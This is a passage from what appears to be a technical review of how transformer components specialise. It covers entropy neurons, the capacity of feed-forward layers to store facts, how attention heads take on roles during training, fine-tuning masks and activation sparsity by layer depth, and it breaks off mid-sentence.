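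$$\text{scores} \approx \frac{W_U (x + n u)}{\text{sd}(x + n u)} \approx \frac{W_U x}{\text{sd}(x + n u)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. (The formula leaves out LayerNorm's other adjustments.) A larger contribution increases the denominator, which shrinks every score by the same factor.

Suppose the scores for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token is still the most likely, but the model's confidence in it is lower.

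To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in prediction loss, first with the LayerNorm scale free to change and then with it held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it.

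The other kind, token-frequency neurons, raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable fallback when the model is unsure.

Both kinds could be useful on almost any text, so they are good counterexamples to the idea that neurons in late layers are task-specific. But the evidence that they are general comes mainly from how they work, because the experiments used general web text and didn't compare separate tasks. Some may be more active in particular situations. For example, when a passage repeats itself, entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if that prediction is wrong.

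Studies that measure only accuracy could easily miss entropy neurons. In the example above, halving the scores leaves the top token unchanged, so accuracy stays the same even though the probability of the right answer may fall from 0.87 to 0.67. Ablation experiments would need to record prediction loss on each task to tell whether these neurons are general or inactive.

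## Training experiments and theory

Most of the evidence so far comes from fully trained models, which can show what a component does but not why it came to do it. Theorists have worked out how much a feed-forward layer can store, and other researchers have frozen layers, tracked attention heads during training and fine-tuned models on single skills. This work suggests that the two layer types may take on different roles because feed-forward layers can learn frequent associations sooner than attention can. The results on layer depth are conflicting.

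### How many facts a feed-forward layer can hold

Theorists treat a set of facts as a table that assigns a value to each key, such as a capital to each country. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) counts a table as stored in a feed-forward layer if the layer's output for every key matches the right value's vector better than any other value's.

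The number of possible tables sets a minimum size for such a layer. With $F$ keys and $V$ possible values there are $V^F$ different tables, so specifying one takes $F \log_2 V$ bits. A table of a thousand facts, each with a thousand possible values, takes about 10,000 bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to $F \log V$. This limit applies to any model, whether it stores the table in feed-forward layers or in attention.

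Dugan and colleagues built layers that reach this limit for some sets of vectors, with 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than a construction from 2024. *MLPs are Hebbians* uses a simpler design and explains more clearly what limits storage. It starts from a matrix that adds up one term for each fact:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}$$

where $k_j$ is the key for fact $j$ and $v_j$ is its value. Suppose there are two facts, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values (1, 0) and (0, 1). The keys have a dot product of 0.6, so looking up the first key returns the first value plus 0.6 times the second, or (1, 0.6). The right value scores 1 and the wrong one 0.6, which leaves a margin of 0.4. The 1 is the signal and the 0.6 is cross-talk from the other fact.

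A gated feed-forward layer can reduce the cross-talk. With random input weights, multiplying its two projections has roughly the effect of squaring the dot product between keys. The cross-talk falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and the margin rises to 0.64. For $F$ facts with randomly spread vectors of length $d$, and a layer of $m$ neurons, the smallest margin is at least

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

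where $C$ is a constant. To keep the margin at a fixed level, $F \log F$ can grow only in proportion to $md$. The number of weights, $W$, is also proportional to $md$, so the layer can hold on the order of $W / \log W$ facts. This is as good as the counting limit allows.

The margin matters because attention rarely puts all its weight on one key. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the first key and 0.3 on the second, the margin in the example drops from 0.64 to about 0.26. *MLPs are Hebbians* tested this by inserting a fact-storing layer into a small transformer whose attention had to find one key among irrelevant tokens. The layer stored every fact as soon as the smallest margin was above zero, but the transformer used the layer reliably only when the margin was clearly larger. Dugan and colleagues also found a trade-off between how many facts a layer stores and how easily the rest of the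 model can use them.

None of this requires specialised neurons. Because the input weights in the simpler design are random, nearly every neuron is active for nearly every fact. According to *MLPs are Hebbians*, schemes that store facts in individual neurons hold fewer facts for their size. The theory therefore supports the idea that a feed-forward layer can store specific facts well, but it can't explain why ablation finds neurons that matter mainly for one task. Trained layers may well store facts in some other way.

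### Why frequent associations end up in feed-forward layers

A layer's capacity doesn't determine what it learns when attention is also available. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a task where both a fixed association and the context help with prediction. In each text, a trigger token appears several times. Half the time a target token follows it, and half the time a generic token does. The target token stays the same within a text but differs between texts, while the generic token is the same in every text. The text ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token.

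This resembles a common choice in language modeling. After "Madrid is located in", a model can reasonably predict "the" from the last word alone, but it needs the rest of the sentence to predict "Spain".

The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, which matches the data. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the target token's probability to about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend to the target and ignore the generic token, so the association between trigger and generic token was mostly in the feed-forward layer. The model learned this association first, within very few training steps.

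A simplified model shows why. It has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer side by side, and all their weights start at zero. With $N$ ordinary tokens and one generic token, it initially gives every token a probability of $1/(N+1)$. The first training step changes the feed-forward weight that links the trigger to token $k$ in proportion to

$$P(k \mid \text{trigger}) - \frac{1}{N+1}$$

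The experiment used 65 ordinary tokens. For the generic token, the change is 0.5 − 1/66, or about 0.485. For any other token, it is 0.5/65 − 1/66, or about −0.007. The feed-forward layer therefore starts to predict the generic token immediately. It can't learn the target, because it reads only the end of the text and the target varies.

Attention layers start learning more slowly than feed-forward layers. While the value matrix is zero, the head's output is zero wherever it attends, so the queries and keys receive no gradient. The value matrix receives one, but the head initially spreads its attention evenly over the text, which dilutes the signal from any one token. Chen and colleagues also identify noise in the gradients as a key reason why the two kinds of layer learn different things.

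Something similar happens in a real model, Pythia 1B. LASER, a technique from 2023, keeps only the strongest directions of a weight matrix. Applying it lowered the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. LASER usually helps most in fairly late feed-forward layers, while models seem to load much of what they know about a subject in earlier ones, so this result need not conflict with the evidence that feed-forward layers store facts.

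These results support a version of the layer-type claim in which attention learns procedures that work for any content and feed-forward layers learn particular associations. However, some of those associations, such as the bigram predictions in early layers, are useful in nearly any text. Chen and colleagues also found that a model without feed-forward layers learned the same association in the value matrix of its attention layer, so the division depends on the model having both kinds of layer.

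### Training with some of the weights frozen

Freezing a component at its random starting values tests whether that component needs training. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style models and froze either the query and key matrices or the feed-forward layers. They also trained a model with fixed random attention weights, which didn't depend on the text.

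| Test | Everything trained | Queries and keys frozen | Feed-forward frozen | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one of up to 30 pairs in the text | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 48.6% |
| Prediction loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | not reported | 3.73 |
| Bits memorised per trained parameter | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 2.18 |

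The memorisation test used 262,144 random pairs, which the model had to store in its weights. Freezing the feed-forward layers hurt memorisation most and hardly affected the tests that depend on the input text. Fixed random attention ruined the model's ability to look things up in the text, but the model memorised as much as it did with frozen queries and keys. This is good evidence that feed-forward layers are better suited to storing associations, and that lookup requires attention that responds to the text.

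The model with frozen queries and keys did surprisingly well. Its attention still depends on the text, because training can change the vectors that the random matrices multiply. The model even formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This result is relevant to the 2023 guess that queries and keys are very general. If random matrices work nearly as well as trained ones, much of a head's specialisation may come from its values or from the outputs of earlier layers. However, the model's accuracy on lookup fell sooner than the fully trained model's as the number of pairs increased.

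Attention also contributes to memorisation. Freezing the queries and keys removed only about 8% of the trainable parameters, yet the share of pairs the model memorised fell from 100% to 69%. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers store knowledge together.

Freezing part of a pretrained model gives similar results. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training Pythia 160M with either the attention heads or the feed-forward layers frozen, and repeatedly inserted a passage to be memorised. When the passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention memorised about 40 tokens, or 80% as many as the fully trainable model. Neither partly frozen model could memorise the passage when it appeared once in every 50,000 examples.

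The study concludes that this kind of memorisation requires training the feed-forward layers, while attention learned from ordinary text can largely be reused. Attention that works on new passages without further training is general in a fairly strong sense. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because the feed-forward layers contain 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads only 17%.

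### How heads take on roles during training

If attention starts out general, specialised heads must form later. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked how they form in OLMo-7B, using 40 snapshots from early and middle training and the final model. They gave each snapshot sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa" and used Ferrando and Voita's method to trace which heads and feed-forward layers contributed to each token.

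They called a head general if it contributed to more than 10% of all tokens in these sentences on average. A relation head passed this threshold only on the answers for one relation, such as capitals, and a fact head only on the answer to a single fact. The table leaves out a small group of heads active mainly on the names of subjects and answers.

| Role | Heads early in training | Heads in the final model | Chance of keeping the role until the next snapshot |
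|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

General heads made up 83% of the active heads at first and 55% at the end. Hakimi and colleagues describe the model as relying on general components first and specialising later. This holds for the model as a whole, but individual heads moved in both directions. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens of training, there were 156 switches from general to relation heads and 181 in the other direction. Most switches to fact heads (427) came from inactive heads, which had previously done little on these sentences. Another 203 came from relation heads and only seven from general heads.

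Another 402 switches went the other way, from fact head back to inactive. Some of this turnover may not be real, because a head close to the 10% threshold could cross it repeatedly without changing what it does. The general heads were general only across sentences about ten kinds of facts, which is a much weaker property than being useful for unrelated tasks. This differs from the fall in circuit reuse during training of a smaller OLMo model, which concerned consistency within a task.

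Heads switched roles often in the early and late layers, and less often in layers 10 to 18 of 32. This is evidence against early heads settling permanently into general roles, because we would then expect the early layers to be among the most stable.

Feed-forward layers changed roles less than heads did. All 32 were active throughout, and most were general. Some moved to relation roles around the time the model's accuracy passed 80%, but those that specialised usually became general again. This seems to be only weak evidence against the layer-type claim, because Hakimi and colleagues used a threshold of 90% for feed-forward layers and 10% for heads, and counted each feed-forward layer as one unit. They acknowledge that both choices could make these layers look more general than they are.

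### Heads that start alike and diverge

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured how heads diverge without first deciding which roles to look for. The local learning coefficient describes how precisely training has to set a group of weights. Let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings that raise the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

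$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

Suppose a head had a single weight $w$, and moving it from its best value raised the loss by $w^2$. The values that raise the loss by at most $t$ would span a range of length $2\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ would divide that length by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ would be 0.5. If the loss rose by $w^4$ instead, the loss surface would be flatter near the best value, and $\lambda$ would be 0.25. A higher coefficient means that the head's weights carry more information. The refined version of the coefficient varies only one head's weights, and can use the loss on a particular kind of text.

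The researchers tracked this coefficient in a two-layer model that had attention but no feed-forward layers. The heads' curves started out similar and then separated into groups that matched the heads' functions at the end of training. Induction heads had low coefficients because they follow a simple rule. Heads with high coefficients had memorised many short sequences of tokens. Some heads changed function, predicting common sequences early in training and becoming previous-token or induction heads later.

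The second layer's two induction heads ended up with almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Removing that head most harmed the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. One version of a general mechanism can therefore be partly specialized for one kind of text. Heads that help to match brackets appeared in both layers. This does not support the depth claim, but a two-layer model is a poor test of it.

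The model had no feed-forward layers, so it had to memorise common sequences in attention, which probably affected the result. In an ordinary transformer, feed-forward neurons might do much of this memorising and leave the heads less specialised. Wang and colleagues warn that the estimated coefficients are more reliable for ranking heads than as exact values.

### Why specialisation takes longer

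Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, explain mathematically why heads start alike. In their model, one token in each text contains a signal and the others contain only noise. Several heads have to find the token with the signal, and the model averages their outputs. In the simplest case, the signal has a constant part and another whose sign flips at random between texts.

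All the heads first learn to detect the constant part, since this helps on every text. The part that flips sign averages to zero, so it doesn't consistently push the heads in either direction. The heads can use it only if one detects the positive version and another detects the negative. Small random differences in their starting weights cause this split.

This explains why specialisation is slower. With vectors of length $D$, a head's initial alignment with the flipping part is about $1/\sqrt{D}$. If the alignment grows exponentially at a rate $c$, it becomes substantial when

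$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, e^{c\tau} \approx 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau \approx \frac{\log D}{2c}$$

For $D$ = 10,000, the alignment starts at about 0.01 and has to double almost seven times. Sagitova and colleagues prove that the constant part requires on the order of $D$ training examples and specialisation requires on the order of $D \log D$.

The result fits what happened in OLMo-7B, where general heads formed first and some later became relation heads. It doesn't describe how most of OLMo-7B's fact heads formed, since they came from inactive heads. The result comes from a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, so it can't show how roles vary with depth or layer type. It also suggests that some heads stay redundant. A redundant head can still do harm because the softmax forces it to attend to something, which adds noise to the average.

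### Groups of neurons settle before single neurons

Feed-forward layers also develop their broad arrangement before the details during training. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a model with an encoder and a decoder, and Switch Transformer, a similar model with a mixture of experts. They scored every encoder neuron by how well its activation predicted the answers to hundreds of yes-or-no questions about word meanings, facts and tasks such as judging sentiment.

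They then compared the rankings of neurons, and of groups of neurons, between consecutive snapshots. The groups were the experts in Switch Transformer and, in T5, clusters produced by a method that divides up an ordinary feed-forward layer. The group rankings stabilized after about 15% of training, and the single-neuron rankings after about 75%. The steadying effect of averaging over a group doesn't fully explain this difference, because random groups took longer to stabilize than the real ones.

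Adding noise to about 3% of T5's groups, all in the last four layers, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. The researchers had chosen these groups using four tasks, but the noise also reduced accuracy on five others. By this ablation measure, the groups were important for several tasks, although all nine involved classifying text.

The neurons that best predicted task answers were in higher layers, while for word meanings and facts, the best neurons at each depth were about equally good. This partly supports the depth claim for feed-forward neurons. But a late neuron could predict an answer well because the model has nearly finished computing it, and some neurons were good at more than one kind of question.

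### Which weights fine-tuning needs to change

Fine-tuning shows where a model can acquire a new skill. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* taught models mathematics from descriptions of theorems, including when each applies and what its variables stand for. It compared tuning every layer with tuning only the feed-forward layers, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen ones. The first three rows of the table show scores on MATH-500, a test of competition-style mathematics, and the last row shows scores on geometry problems with diagrams.

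| Model | Before tuning | All layers tuned | Only feed-forward layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | 39.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.5% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

On MATH-500, tuning only the feed-forward layers produced about half to nine tenths of the full gain. The study suggests that these layers are the main store of rules for reasoning. But it reports no results for tuning attention alone, and if that worked equally well, these scores would be little evidence of where the rules are stored. As with editing facts, a good place to make a change may not be where the model normally stores the information.

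Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, let training change every weight and then asked which changes mattered. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, code and precise instruction-following. If fine-tuning changed weight $i$ by $\Delta w_i$, its score is

$$s_i = (\Delta w_i)^2 \, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a running average of the weight's squared gradients, which the training software already records. A large $v_i$ suggests that the loss is sensitive to that weight. For example, a change of 0.01 with $v_i = 4$ scores 0.0004, while a change of 0.02 with $v_i = 0.25$ scores only 0.0001.

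Keeping the highest-scoring 40% of changes and resetting the other weights to their original values preserved each model's performance on its own skill. In the code model, keeping only 20% of the changes raised the HumanEval score from 78.8% to 83.4%, so the method seems to find changes that matter.

The researchers then compared the three sets of weights, which they call masks. In the value and output matrices of layers 1 to 16, the masks overlapped heavily and showed no clear pattern. In layers 17 to 31, all three masks overlapped in some regions and barely overlapped in others. Blocks of columns in the output matrix correspond to individual heads, so this pattern suggests that the upper layers contain both general heads and heads for particular skills.

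This is close to what the depth claim predicts, and it comes from a model in which Bair and colleagues found the main code head in layer 24. However, the same split appeared to some extent in layers 1 and 2. The masks also show what fine-tuning changed rather than what the finished model uses. In the first layer's queries and keys, the three models shared 97.8% of the weights they reset. Early attention could therefore be essential to all three skills and still hardly appear in the masks. The researchers didn't remove the supposed specialist heads to see which skills suffered.

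The masks don't support a simple division between attention and feed-forward layers either, because the kind of layer that has to change for a new skill seems to depend on the skill. Mathematics had the densest changes in the query and key matrices, often twice as dense as those for instruction-following. Instruction-following and code had more of their changes in the feed-forward layers, especially from layer 23 upwards.

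### General late heads and task-specific early ones

In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) found almost the opposite of what the depth claim predicts. Lin compared a pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on a new task with a GPT-2 trained on that task from scratch. Both models had 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

The task comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to study decision-making in animals. Each prompt names a context, either motion or colour, and gives numbers for the evidence in each. The model has to compare the two numbers for the named context and ignore the others. If $c$ is the strength of the evidence, the numbers for motion are

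$$\text{left} = \frac{1 - c}{2}, \qquad \text{right} = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

and the numbers for green and red follow the same formula, with a separate value of $c$. Suppose the numbers are 0.4 for left, 0.6 for right, 0.7 for green and 0.3 for red. If the context is motion, the answer is "Choose right". If it is colour, the stronger evidence is for green, which means "Choose left".

Training from scratch took about ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy as fine-tuning. Lin then removed each head in turn by setting its attention weights to zero. In the fine-tuned model, removing certain heads in the middle and later layers, including L5H7, L8H3, L9H3 and L11H8, reduced accuracy most. The same heads were important across several fine-tuning runs with different settings. Their attention patterns didn't seem tailored to the task, so Lin suggests that they developed during pretraining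 and are useful for language in general.

In the model trained from scratch, only removing first-layer heads caused a drastic drop in performance. These heads attended to the numbers in the prompt, which looks like a solution specific to this task. Lin also trained classifiers to predict the model's response from each head's output. In this model, the first layer's outputs were less informative than those of later layers, so the first layer probably picks out the numbers and later layers compare them. No single later head was essential, perhaps because several could make the comparison.

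The fine-tuned model is stronger evidence against the depth claim, because it was trained on ordinary text before it learned the task. But the evidence that its late heads are general is indirect, because Lin relied on their attention patterns and didn't test whether removing them harmed unrelated tasks. The heads could also be general only across tasks that end in a short choice, like the mover heads that several word puzzles share.

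The model trained from scratch is a weaker counterexample. It was trained on only one task, so nothing in its training favored general heads in any layer. It does show that heads in the first layer don't have to be general. If early heads in ordinary language models are general, the variety of the training text is probably part of the reason. Lin also notes that the study covers one task and relies largely on qualitative observations. Testing the original GPT-2 on unrelated tasks after removing L8H3 and the other important heads would show whether those heads are general.

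## How many neurons are active, by component and depth

Feed-forward neurons are off far more often than attention neurons, but this does not necessarily explain why they separate tasks better. A neuron that is off nearly all the time may specialize, but it may also help with every task. The published figures also depend heavily on how researchers count active neurons.

### Counting zeros or tolerating errors

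With ReLU, sparsity is simple to define. If $s$ of a layer's $m$ neurons are above zero on a token, then

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{s}{m}$$

averaged over many tokens. The neurons at zero add nothing to the residual stream, so skipping them would leave the output unchanged.

GELU and SiLU almost never produce exact zeros, so researchers need a rule for which small activations to ignore. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, keep the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a share $p$ of the total:

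$$\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} |v_i| \;\ge\; p \sum_i |v_i|$$

Suppose six activations have sizes 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 10. With $p = 0.8$, the rule keeps the first two and sets the other four to zero, for a sparsity of 67%. With $p = 0.9$, it keeps the first three, for a sparsity of 50%. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity, among many tested values of $p$, at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

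Figures from the two methods aren't comparable, because counting zeros measures how many neurons are inactive, while critical sparsity measures how much the model can lose before its answers get worse. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) compares two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one with ReLU in its gated feed-forward layers and one with SiLU. In the ReLU model, an average of 911 of each layer's 5,632 neurons were active on a token, a sparsity of 84%. In the SiLU model, all 5,632 were nonzero, so its sparsity was zero. Yet the two models scored about the same on seven reasoning tests, 46.4% and 47.1%.

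Critical sparsity also varies with the task. Szatkowski and colleagues measured it in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with the same architecture as Llama 3 8B, and found that it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a pronoun-resolution test, to 83% on PIQA. A neuron that counts as off for one task may therefore count as on for another. Critical sparsity also depends on which values the researchers set to zero. In a gated layer, these can be the input, the gate or the product of two projections, and models usually tolerate the most zeros in the product. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size.

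### Dead neurons and word detectors in OPT

Some neurons never fire. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) tested OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, code and court opinions. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the feed-forward neurons stayed at zero throughout. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live neurons also fired most rarely.

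Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect simple patterns, such as particular words. These patterns are limited in number, so a large model can give many of them their own neuron and still have neurons left over. Later layers represent finer distinctions in meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so each neuron has to help represent many of them.

Some of the live early neurons are token detectors. A neuron counts as one if it fires at least 95% of the time that any of a small group of tokens appears, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activity. The tokens in a group are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", or "he", "him" and "himself". Over 80% of detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens they detect, which helps remove the current word from the residual stream, while also promoting words that might come next. Each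 layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but successive layers mostly cover different tokens, and together they cover more than 10,000.

Token detectors are still rare. The largest model has 5,351 of them among roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons, or about 0.2%. A larger share of the live neurons in its early layers fire almost only on one to five tokens, but most of these don't fire reliably enough to count as detectors, presumably because they also depend on the surrounding text. The paper reports similar results for phrases of two and three tokens.

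The pattern also depends on details of the architecture. OPT-350M has no dead neurons, and its neurons aren't tied to a few tokens in the same way. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies LayerNorm after each attention and feed-forward layer instead of before.

Dead neurons may also be an accident of training instead of spare capacity. A ReLU neuron that is off on every input receives no gradient, so it can't easily recover. Cetin and colleagues found that over 30% of neurons died early in training when they penalised large activations. They then trained another model in the same way, but after every step they mixed a little random noise into the input weights of any dead neurons. This almost eliminated dead neurons, while the average number active on a token stayed at 29 and accuracy rose slightly, from 46.2% to 46.6%. Two models can therefore be equally sparse on each token and differ greatly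 in how many neurons they ever use. (This study called a neuron dead if it was off for about a million tokens, a much looser standard than the one for OPT.)

### Sparsity by depth in other models

Cetin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average absolute activation multiplied by a small coefficient. At the strength they recommend, only 29 of 5,632 neurons are active on an average token, a sparsity of 99.5%. The first two layers have the fewest active neurons, and the number peaks around layer 6. The paper describes the sparsity pattern as peaking in the early-middle layers, but this peak is in the number of active neurons, so sparsity is lowest there.

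They note that earlier work places much of a model's reasoning and knowledge retrieval at this peak. This fits the evidence that early and middle feed-forward layers supply facts about a subject. But the peak's location depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, the peak is around layer 13, still in the first half of the model. With a penalty strong enough to leave an average of less than one active neuron per layer, there are two peaks, one around the second layer and one in the last.

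Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B reaches high sparsity without any penalty. Of its 52 blocks, 24 are feed-forward layers and most of the rest are Mamba layers, which move information between tokens without attention. Its activation function is the square of ReLU, so it produces exact zeros. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured an average sparsity of 92.7% on about a million tokens of web text. Sparsity was 97.2% in layer 1, where about 600 of 21,504 neurons were active, and 86.5% in layer 27, where about 2,900 were active.

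In a small transformer with the same activation function, Zhu and colleagues found that sparsity started near 50% and rose to 82% during training. Random weights make about half of the inputs to ReLU positive, so the initial 50% is expected and the rest is learned.

| Model | Activation function | Measure | Depth pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, except the 350M model | ReLU | Neurons that never fire | Many in the first half, none in the second |
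| 1.5B model, no penalty | Gated ReLU | Active neurons per token | Fewest in the first few layers, most around layer 13 |
| 1.5B model, recommended penalty | Gated ReLU | Active neurons per token | Fewest in the first two layers, most around layer 6 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | Exact zeros, selected layers | 97.2% in layer 1, 86.5% in layer 27, 93.6% in layer 51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gated SiLU | Critical sparsity | Layer averages fairly even, with large differences between experts |
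| LLaDA-8B | Gated SiLU | Critical sparsity, selected layers | Slightly lower in the middle layers |

In most of the ReLU models, the first layers are sparse. The late layers have no dead neurons in OPT, but in Nemotron-H they are nearly as sparse as the early ones, so sparsity doesn't simply decline with depth. If sparse layers were the specialised ones, the first feed-forward layers would be among the most specialised in the model, which is the reverse of the depth claim about attention.

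Google has released a model, Gemma 3n, with layers designed to exploit activation sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues mention it as a sign that sparsity is becoming useful for speed, but they don't say which layers are sparse or why. If only some are, Google could have chosen them to reduce computation rather than because the layers do different things.

### Attention neurons have no off state

Attention neurons have no activation function to hold them at zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the activations of attention neurons in RoBERTa in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. Most have a roughly symmetrical distribution with a single peak at zero, either close to normal or more sharply peaked (double exponential). A minority are centred elsewhere, and at least one has two peaks, neither at zero.

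Sparsity means little for such neurons, since any cutoff for counting them as off is arbitrary. With a cutoff of half a standard deviation from zero, a normally distributed neuron would be off 38% of the time and a double-exponential one 51%. The shape of the distribution may itself result from mixing many unrelated signals, since their sums tend towards a normal distribution. A head could therefore contain sparse signals that don't appear in any single neuron, because the coordinates of its values are arbitrary.

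The distributions also affect what ablation does. Pochinkov and colleagues propose that each neuron has a default value, usually zero, which it takes when the text contains nothing relevant to it. Fixing the neuron at a constant far from this default then adds noise as well as removing information. They therefore suggest peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and fixes the neuron at the middle of the fullest one.

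Suppose a neuron is near −1 on 70% of tokens and near +1 on the rest. Zero ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation sets it to −0.4, values the neuron almost never takes. Peak ablation sets it to −1. For a neuron with a single symmetrical peak at zero, all three methods set it to 0.

The team tested this by removing randomly chosen attention neurons from four models, 10% at a time. The table shows how often two of the language models predicted the right token after losing half their attention neurons.

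| Model | Intact | Peak ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% |

Peak ablation did the least damage here, but the differences are small compared with the overall drop. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons removed, the order reversed, with zero ablation leaving 11.2% accuracy and peak ablation 6.4%. Replacing activations with those from random or generated text was far worse at the 50% level, leaving Mistral with 18 to 27% accuracy. Zero ablation is therefore a reasonable choice for most attention neurons, and it probably isn't the main reason pruning them was less selective in OPT.

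Activity ratios are more vulnerable to neurons with unusual distributions. For example, a neuron might stay near 2 but vary by about 0.5 on code and 0.1 on prose. Its mean absolute activation is about 2 on both, so selective pruning would treat it as general. Measuring distances from the peak would reveal the difference in variation. It would also help with a neuron that has one peak for prose and another for code, which a score based on absolute size can miss entirely. Only a minority of attention neurons are off-centre, so this correction might not change the comparison with feed-forward neurons much. Nobody seems to have rerun selective pruning with it.

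### Heads that do little on a given input

Whole heads can be nearly inactive even though their neurons have no off state. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran OPT models with 30 to 175 billion parameters twice on each input. In the first run, they recorded which heads and feed-forward neurons produced large outputs, and in the second they used only those. The predictions stayed about the same with up to 80% of heads and 95% of feed-forward neurons left out.

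A head that Liu and colleagues left out for one input could be needed for another. They compared three heads from one layer on a sentence about a shipping company, where the next word should be "Truck". Two attended strongly to "like" and "shipping", while the third spread its attention fairly evenly. Dropping the third head didn't change the prediction, and heads with even attention also tended to have small outputs. To predict which heads and neurons an input would need, they had to consider the surrounding text as well as the current token.

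The 80% figure is much higher than the 12% of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off for each input without lowering MMLU scores. Model size may be part of the reason. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) found that perplexity rose only modestly in all the models it tested when about half the heads were active, and that larger models needed a smaller share. The studies also used different models, tests and limits on acceptable performance loss, so we can't tell from these figures how many heads a typical model needs.

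*Polar Sparsity* keeps every head in the first layer active, because attention layers differ in importance, and applies the same sparsity to all later layers. This fits the evidence that many tasks depend on some heads in the first two layers. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the direction of the residual stream changes most in the first layer of OPT and very little between later ones. But because all the later layers get the same sparsity, the method can't show whether heads grow more specialised with depth.

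Attention heads can switch roles even within one text. *SparseLoRA* (2025), a method for faster fine-tuning, leaves open the possibility that a head that only averages the text for one token is critical for another. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) sorts the heads of Llama 3.1 8B by entropy, a measure of how widely each spreads its attention, and finds that the sorting changes with the context.

Some properties of heads are more stable. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) measured how many tokens each retrieval head in a Qwen3 coding model needs to read. The number varied greatly between heads, but the heads' ranking stayed much the same as the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One retrieval head, in layer 2, read about 4,500 tokens of the shortest text. Both findings can be true, because making a text longer is different from changing the kind of text.

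None of these experiments shows whether the inactive heads are task-specific. A head needed on a fifth of inputs might be needed on a fifth of the inputs in every task, or on all the inputs in one task out of five.

### Sparse neurons that serve every task

The same ambiguity applies to feed-forward neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on a share $f_A$ of tokens in code and $f_B$ in prose, and the test data contains equal amounts of each. Its overall firing rate is

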